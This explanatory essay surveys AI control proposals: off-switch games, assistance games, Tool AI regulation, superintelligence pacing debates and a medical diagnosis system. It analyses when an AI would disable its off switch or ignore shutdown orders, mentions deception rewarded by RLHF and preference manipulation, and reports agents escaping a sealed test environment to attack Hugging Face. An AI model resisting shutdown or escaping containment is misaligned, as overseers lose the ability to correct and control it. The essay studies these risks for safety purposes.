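Waiting is best because the person will use the switch only when the action is bad. A robot that aims for a good result and is uncertain about its own judgement will therefore wait, even without a built-in instinct for obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot does strictly better by leaving the switch alone whenever the person always decides correctly and the robot is uncertain whether the action will turn out good or bad.

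Real people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*. This is less than 4, the value of acting at once, when *e* is greater than one third. A robot that expects a higher error rate than that will act without waiting for the person's decision.

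The robot also becomes less tolerant of mistakes as it grows more confident. With the same payoffs, its choice changes as follows:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that was certain would defer only to someone who never made a mistake. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of human error, because they assume the same error rate for every decision. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed, people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli,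 Facchini and Zaffalon modelled people with limited powers of reasoning and again found that a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine far more capable than people might have similar grounds for overruling adults. Deference is therefore weakest in the case that worries people most, a superhuman machine that is highly confident in its judgements.

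Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In the same team's simulations, such a robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A company would face commercial pressure to sell the more confident machine.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute has a more basic objection. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, or "fully updated" on the evidence, it has no further reason to let people correct it. A machine that expects to reach this point might resist shutdown beforehand, so that it can finish learning and then act.

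The worked example shows why. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, investigate for itself and act only if it found that the action was good. If the investigation were reliable and took no time or resources, this would be worth 8, the same as waiting for a perfect judge. Waiting for an ordinary person would be worth 8 − 12*e*, which is less whenever *e* is above zero. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they acknowledged that other sources might give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

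Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want does them no harm by ignoring the switch. The objection therefore depends on the machine learning the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how this could happen with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about what people want and would presumably ask them about colours, but no answer would make it give up on paperclips, because its designers left that possibility out.

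*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. A machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on something only the person knows. A programmer may also have made a sign error, with a probability of 10 per cent, that causes the machine to value the −50 outcome at +54. A machine with this fault takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, and ignores an order to shut down. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. No strategy can make up for that, since the best possible outcome is worth only 2.

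Carey then supposed that engineers had hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person could now ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it did something else, for an average gain of 0.9. Even this protection failed in a version of the game where the machine could take a route that avoided the switch.

Russell's answer to the missing possibility is to have the machine give at least a small probability to every preference people could conceivably have, so that enough evidence could always correct it. But two years before Russell's book, Carey had pointed out that nobody can compute with all possible preferences, so engineers will have to use approximations, any of which could contain a mistake. Carey invented these games to show a failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often it would happen. Still, people want an off switch in case the design is wrong, so a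 switch that works only if the design is right is a poor safeguard. Carey would prefer one that depends on a small module engineers can check thoroughly. An assistance game could also have such a switch.

A robot can be hard to correct even if its list of possible goals is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. Once two blocks are in place, the shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially assigns a 75 per cent probability to the wrong shape.

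The person puts a block at the side. Anyone who wanted the right shape would do this, but so would half of those who wanted the other one. The robot's confidence in the right shape therefore rises only from 25 to 40 per cent, so it puts the last block on top, which completes the wrong shape. Starting with a block on top would not have helped either, so the person has no move that prevents the mistake.

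Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat each move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown this by putting a block on top, so when they put it at the side, the robot concludes that they didn't want that shape. The robot then gets the shape right however wrong its starting guess was. The proof covers only games in which one move can reveal the goal, and few real tasks meet that condition. But it shows that a machine's assumptions about how people communicate can matter as much as its uncertainty about their goals.

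Even a machine that learns people's preferences perfectly may give them what they want without leaving them the authority to decide, because the assistance game protects that authority only while their decisions improve the outcome. If people value making certain choices themselves, that preference is part of θ, and a good assistant would respect it. Anyone who thinks people should keep the final say regardless would have to add that as a separate requirement.

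### How current models get their objectives, and a test in Minecraft

Companies do not generally train their leading models by solving assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for AI assistants. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, then to imitate good responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward it for responses that human raters prefer. Developers also reward models for completing tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model's objective results from all this training, and nobody gives it an explicit list of what the user might want, with a probability for each.

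Laidlaw and colleagues see two faults in RLHF. It may reward deception, because raters can be fooled, and it tends to score one response at a time, which discourages a model from asking a question now to give a better answer later. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argued that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human goals and pursue them for itself, and he pointed to chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them. He also admitted that assistance games were still some distance from producing a replacement for ChatGPT.

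Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, because the calculations become extremely hard as the number grows. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person and an AI assistant can both place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, but only the person can see the blueprint of the house they are building. They share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

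A standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. It learned by practising with a simulated builder, which the researchers based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

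The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants they had trained more like today's products. One predicted the builder's next action, much as a coding tool completes a line of code, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human helper. A simulated builder needed about 245 actions when working alone. The two comparison assistants saved it only four or five actions, while AssistanceZero saved it about 65 and built around 26 per cent of the house.

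Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

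This is good evidence that the method can work with far more goals than researchers had managed before, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the way companies train their models. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which they thought would be difficult to apply to their game. The imitation-trained assistant also learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise at length in simulation.

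The experiment also shows that assistance games do little to keep people involved in the work. An AlphaZero program that could see the blueprint finished 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. The assistant needed a human partner mainly because it couldn't see the blueprint. If someone could hand over a complete plan at the start of a task, nothing in an assistance game would make the machine keep that person working.

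Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by treating each message as a move in the game. At the end, another model would judge whether the user's hidden task had been completed, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user. Theorists are also making progress towards easier calculations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. These methods guarantee that the pair's average reward will approach at least 63 per cent of that from the best joint strategy.

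### Behaviour that misleads, and people who disagree

The third principle relies on behaviour as evidence, but people often act against their own wishes. Russell observes that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that somebody who lost a chess game wanted to lose. He thinks machines will need a realistic model of how people think, including their limited ability to plan ahead.

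The Minecraft experiment supports him on this. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human builders. Those that assumed people choose nearly the best action predicted real people's behaviour poorly, and assistants trained with those models performed worst. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. But every participant had a blueprint to follow, so the experiment tested whether an assistant can work out a clear goal from clumsy behaviour. That is easier than helping someone who is unsure what they want or wants something they will regret.

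People's preferences also change, and a machine can influence them. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also worries that it could gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. An assistant that did this could score well on its objective but defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Russell treats this as an open problem, and making the machine uncertain about preferences doesn't solve it.

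The basic assistance game has only one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people who want different things. Theorems about voting apply here and imply that people may do better by misrepresenting their wishes. Suppose a robot watches how the people in an office set the thermostat and then picks the average. Someone who wants 21 degrees might set it to 25 to raise that average.

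Fickinger and colleagues examined how far the burden of such a pretence would discourage it, since the person in the office would have to sit in the heat while the robot watched. This helps when a liar has to give up a lot, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's strong wish against the mild wishes of many, or whether a sadist's preferences should count at all. These are old questions in ethics and economics. A machine that acts for millions of people would need some answer, and its designer would be choosing that answer for everyone else.

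An assistance game also does not prevent misuse, since somebody who wanted power could build a different kind of machine. Russell is pessimistic about stopping this because governments have had so little success against malicious software.

### Power to act as the objective

Some researchers want to avoid inferring people's preferences in such detail, so they propose training AI to increase people's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to affect what happens. The usual measure, taken from information theory, is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry into later states of the world. Somebody who can reliably bring about any one of four different outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the same thing happens whatever they do, they have none.

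*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to agents that use language models. It argues that human values are hard to express as a reward and change over time, and that optimising for them can lead to manipulation. The proposed agent instead does the parts of a task that are obvious and generally useful. A coding assistant might write the routine opening of a program, then stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The agent uses empowerment as a proxy for the unknown reward in an assistance game. Russell similarly argues that even a robot with no idea what people prefer would have reason to give them more options.

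This objective is better suited than preference satisfaction to the danger of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone deciding to take it from them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) refers to that danger and extends the idea from one user to a whole population. The AI would maximise a measure of human power that accounts for how fairly power is distributed among people and over time. Some rule about distribution is needed because giving one person more power can leave others with less.

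Counting options gives a choice between four ice creams the same score, 2 bits, as a choice between four careers. A sensible measure therefore needs some information about what people value, which the approach was meant to do without. An AI that empowered everyone would also empower people who want to do harm.

An option is also of little use to people who no longer know how to exercise it. Russell fears that even perfectly safe machines could leave humanity "progressively enfeebled". The machines might offer to leave some tasks to people so that they keep up their skills, but that takes effort, and customers may prefer machines that help more than is good for them. The measure in *A Fair Objective* could in principle capture some of this loss, because it models how people actually behave, including the limits of their reasoning. A doctor who was free to overrule an AI's diagnosis but had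 forgotten how to diagnose patients would then count as having lost power.

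## Building tools instead of AGI

An assistance game changes a machine's goals but doesn't limit its capabilities. Limits are proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that governments should stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence. Companies would instead build what he calls Tool AI, powerful systems that people direct and can always stop.

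### Where three properties meet

Aguirre doesn't object to machines that beat people at particular tasks, as chess programs do. He worries about systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or somebody could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones.
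- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

These tests sort some familiar systems as follows:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong, if it drives as well as a skilled person |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot (2023) | Weak | Strong | Weak |
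| Coding agent (2026) | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The first three rows follow Aguirre's examples, except that he does not rate the car's intelligence. The coding agent is harder to place. Aguirre listed "advanced coding assistants" as Tool AI, and a typical assistant of early 2025 suggested code for a programmer to accept or reject. A 2026 agent can take a request, write the program, run it and fix errors. It runs on a general model even though its job sounds narrow, and a system that can write any program can do most of what a computer can do. A series of ordinary upgrades therefore moved coding products into Aguirre's danger zone.

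People keep some control over a system that lacks one of the three properties. A chess program may make a move nobody expected, but it only plays chess. If a system only gives advice, somebody still has to decide whether to follow it. People can often catch the mistakes of a system less competent than they are. A system with all three properties can replace a person entirely, which is why it is valuable to companies.

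Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern could not follow what the company was doing. The comparison is much less convincing for machines at about human level, which Aguirre concedes might be manageable. His case against AGI therefore also depends on the claim that competition and self-improvement would soon take such machines past that level.

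### Computing caps, liability and licences

Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Aguirre proposes requiring developers to report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. He would ban any model that exceeds 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ per second. The 10²⁷ cap is about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4, and no model had reached it when he wrote.

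The second cap is meant to stop AI from thinking much faster than people can follow. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in a test where people need 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. At the cap, o3 would take about as long as a person. But a simpler chatbot needs at most about 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as people do, so the cap would let it run 10,000 times faster than that.

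A company could try to avoid the first cap by training a small model on the outputs of a huge one. Aguirre would therefore count all the computing that contributed to a model, including the computing used to train any other model that supplied its data.

He would enforce the caps through the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Chipmakers could build in locks like those that disable a stolen phone. A large cluster of chips would then need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running, and the authority could switch off a model by withholding permission.

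The caps would become less effective as programmers found ways to get the same results with less computing. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computing each year for the same performance. At that rate, a system that needed ten times the permitted computing in March 2025 would fit under the cap by late 2027. He acknowledges that regulators might have to keep lowering the limit, and that computing might eventually stop being a useful measure.

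He also proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are strong in all three properties, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could bring criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. These rules would give companies a reason to leave out one of the three properties even before a regulator exists.

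Licensing would follow in five tiers. A "safety case" here is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
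| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on harm and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

AlphaFold and GPT-4 would be in tier 1, while a 2026 coding agent would probably be in tier 3. A government that adopted the plan now would therefore have to restrict products that many businesses already use. Aguirre himself warned that withdrawing a system is exceedingly difficult once it has spread.

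### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Aguirre's institute has since helped build a political coalition around similar ideas. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, its members drafted a set of principles at several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. They published the principles in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. As an alternative, it proposes trustworthy, controllable tools that increase what people can do.

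The declaration has 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and responsibility and accountability for AI companies. Several address issues that Aguirre's three properties do not cover, such as chatbots that encourage children to become emotionally attached to them.

The principles on control are closest to his essay. Under them, operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Nobody may develop superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

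That last demand comes almost word for word from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute organised in October 2025. According to Hardin, the statement's first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates. This was the statement's only demand, while the declaration makes it part of a much broader programme. Neither bans AGI as such. For highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, the declaration requires independent review before development begins, which is closer to Aguirre's third tier than to a ban.

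The declaration has a wide coalition behind it. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Unions, evangelical leaders and some of the researchers behind other proposals for human-centred AI, including Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Daron Acemoglu, have signed too. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, is also a signatory, though he plans to build superintelligence within limited domains. The declaration's website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations.

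None of the leading AI companies appears among the organisations listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Their absence makes agreement on principles easier, but they are the companies that would have to change. The agreement is also fairly loose, since signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the declaration. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, added its own statement, rejecting the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and asking for workers to have a say in when and how companies develop and use the technology.

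The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Asked to choose between two visions of AI, 80 per cent chose the one in which AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harm. Ten per cent chose the one in which progress is fast, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, there are few heavy rules, and markets decide what works.

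This result is weaker than it looks, because the first option combined many attractive things and mentioned no costs. Respondents might have answered differently if it had included slower medical progress or a risk of falling behind China. The questions about single principles are more informative. 69 per cent of respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it, while 9 per cent disagreed. 83 per cent agreed with requiring a means of prompt shutdown. Asking people whether they agree with a statement tends to inflate support, but probably not by enough to reverse margins like these.

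### The case against full autonomy

Some critics would use autonomy alone to decide which systems should not be built. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels of control. At the lowest, the model's text has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer has laid out, and at the third it chooses which tool to use and how. At the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

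Their main claim is that risk rises as people hand over more control. One reason is that errors accumulate. A wrong fact in a chatbot's answer may mislead a reader, but an agent can act on the same error and build further steps on it. Aguirre calculates that an agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about half the time. Attackers also have more to gain from a system that can act. Somebody who hijacks an agent with access to private files can make it send those files out.

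Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can also make an agent more helpful, for instance to a blind person on a busy staircase. The greater risk that comes with more autonomy therefore isn't enough to justify a ban. They oppose the highest level of autonomy because a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control, and people would then be unable to correct its other faults. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

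Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on whether their constraints hold. An agent in a sealed test environment is only semi-autonomous by this definition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was meant to be sealed and attacked Hugging Face, where all four co-authors worked when they wrote the paper. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would have done little to prevent this, because OpenAI had not meant to build any.

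### Why tools turn into agents

The idea of Tool AI and the main objection to it are both much older than Aguirre's essay. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute for overlooking the difference between tools and agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He suggested that a far more intelligent system could likewise calculate which action best served a given purpose and show people the answer without acting on it.

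Yudkowsky replied that the comparison fails for plans that people cannot check. A driver can look at a route and see roughly what is wrong with it, but nobody could inspect a very long plan for reorganising an economy so easily. If the system's way of scoring plans left out something important, the system might recommend a harmful plan, and people would carry it out. So keeping a person between the plan and the action offers less protection as the plans get harder to understand.

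The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would outcompete tools even if the tools were safe. One reason is that a person who has to approve every step slows the system down and costs money, so a firm that removes the person will outcompete one that does not. In share trading, for example, people cannot react within milliseconds.

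His other reason was that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and it can learn from the results, whereas a tool can use only what people give it. If he is right, agents will often beat tools even at giving advice.

Events have supported Gwern so far. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Aguirre admitted in 2025 that general AI had been tool-like largely because it was not competent enough for anyone to trust it with complex actions, and that companies were already turning to agents.

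Aguirre does not expect AI tools to remain tools without intervention, so his plan aims to change what companies find profitable. A firm will think harder about removing the human from a system if doing so exposes it to strict liability and its directors to prosecution. Agents spread in the years before 2026, when companies faced few such penalties, so their success shows how attractive they are but not what firms would do under different rules. Governments have made firms accept costly limits in other industries, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals.

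Liability has a limit, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned was worth. Aguirre accepts that regulation has to deal with the largest risks.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay's web edition, he asks designers to keep people in control by involving them centrally and leaving the key decisions to them. He says that when a system does act by itself, its developer should give a numerical estimate of its chance of failure and justify it, as aircraft makers do. He hopes that mathematicians, helped by AI, will eventually prove that certain programs have properties such as a working off switch. Today, engineers can prove only simple properties of fairly short programs.

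Until such proofs exist for large systems, one part of Aguirre's plan remains fragile. It would let developers combine several limited components into a highly general and highly capable system, provided people could monitor it and control it strictly. Such a system would already have two of the three properties, and somebody could add the third, autonomy, by letting it carry out its own recommendations. That change takes little computing, so the caps would not prevent it, and an inspector would find it hard to detect. The plan would therefore depend on enforcing the rules against everyone with a copy.

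Aguirre thinks the world would lose surprisingly little by forgoing AGI, because researchers with good tools could achieve most of what it promises. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that if AGI has some further benefit, humanity can wait for it and almost everyone will still enjoy it. That is true of humanity as a whole, but not of people who are ill now. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, often makes this point, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

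### Competition and the calls to slow down

A company that gave up AGI while its rivals continued would probably lose customers and staff to them, and a country that did so would worry about losing its military lead. In 2026 several leading companies publicly acknowledged the problem. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary.

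Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

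Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second might need an exemption from competition law, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

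Amodei's proposal is very different from Aguirre's. He hopes for an extra year or two to make increasingly powerful AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. The two men are closest on self-improvement. Amodei wants a law with speed limits that prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration would forbid autonomous self-improvement.

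Amodei's rivals quickly agreed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from release (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That is a large qualification, because both the Hugging Face attack and the self-improvement that worries Amodei took place inside companies, where delaying a public release has no effect. At the end of September, OpenAI did delay a new model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and Altman said the company sometimes chose not to train a model.

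Others doubted that these companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head, Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei's strategy of staying at the front to set a good example also encourages other companies to race. These are good reasons for outsiders to enforce any slowdown, but they have less bearing on whether one is needed.

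Trump rejected the idea within a day. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen. Later that month he promised never to stifle AI and described a race with China in which there would be no second place, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Chinese response was also hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto), called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

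Aguirre argues that no country can win the race to superintelligence. If the first country to build a superintelligence could control it, each country would do best to build one whatever its rival did, and only an agreement that both could verify would stop them. But a country gains nothing by finishing first if nobody can control a superintelligence, so it has good reason to hold back even without a treaty. He therefore describes the contest between the US and China as a race to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first".

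Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, so it matters a lot to him who builds it. He and Aguirre disagree mostly about whether control is possible, and no experiment can settle that yet. A government that was unsure whether it could control the AI might still race to build it, because even a modest chance of control could look better than relying on a rival's restraint. Aguirre would need to persuade both governments that the chance was close to zero, or give them a reliable way to check on each other, which his chip controls are meant to do.

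### What governments have adopted

Governments have required some disclosure and risk management from AI developers, but they have not adopted the central limits in Aguirre's plan. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids certain uses of AI and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold Aguirre chose for reporting. Aguirre criticizes the act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

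The US government has gone back and forth on regulating AI. A 2023 executive order made developers register models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government later rescinded it. In May 2026 Trump dropped a planned order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, then signed a slimmer version, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX helped stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator.

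Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was still divided and inactive in mid-September. That month the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but does not limit what either country builds. A White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. In November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law on the most advanced AI might contain, including risk assessments, audits and permanent evaluators inside companies. Neither Aguirre's computing caps nor the prohibition on superintelligence has become law in the US.

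## Superintelligence with people in charge

Companies are still free to decide whether to build superintelligence, and what kind. Two plans from people at large AI companies aim for superintelligence but try to keep people in charge of it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published his in November 2025, and Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta published theirs in December. Suleyman would limit what the superintelligence can do, while Weston and Foerster propose no such limits and rely on people taking part in the research that produces it.

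### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes extremely advanced AI that always serves people. Suleyman wants systems that tackle particular problems, mostly within a single domain such as medicine, and have limited autonomy. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI and says that avoiding harm has to come before speeding up progress.

His reasons are pessimistic, even though he is hiring people to build superintelligence. A system that kept learning would grow ever smarter than the people responsible for it. They would have to contain it (secure and control it) and align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them), and they could never stop doing either because the system would keep changing. Every other company and government with such a system would have to succeed too. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met in industry,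 research or policy has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee this.

Suleyman thinks a set of domain-specific superintelligences would be easier to contain and align. This is plausible, since a system that excelled at diagnosis but had no knowledge of computer networks could hardly break into one. But specialisation would only reduce the problem, and only if the systems really are narrow. His three examples are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion, and the companion would need to be very general to help everyone learn, get things done and talk through ideas.

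He also admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and he hopes that companies and governments will coordinate to prevent this.

### A test that doctors lost

Suleyman's main evidence that the plan can work is a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They turned each case into an interactive exercise in which a doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name the disease.

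A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because an answer of "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the software estimates what the visits and tests would have cost in the US.

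MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's model o3, working without the panel, focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons found inside the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

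The overall results were:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

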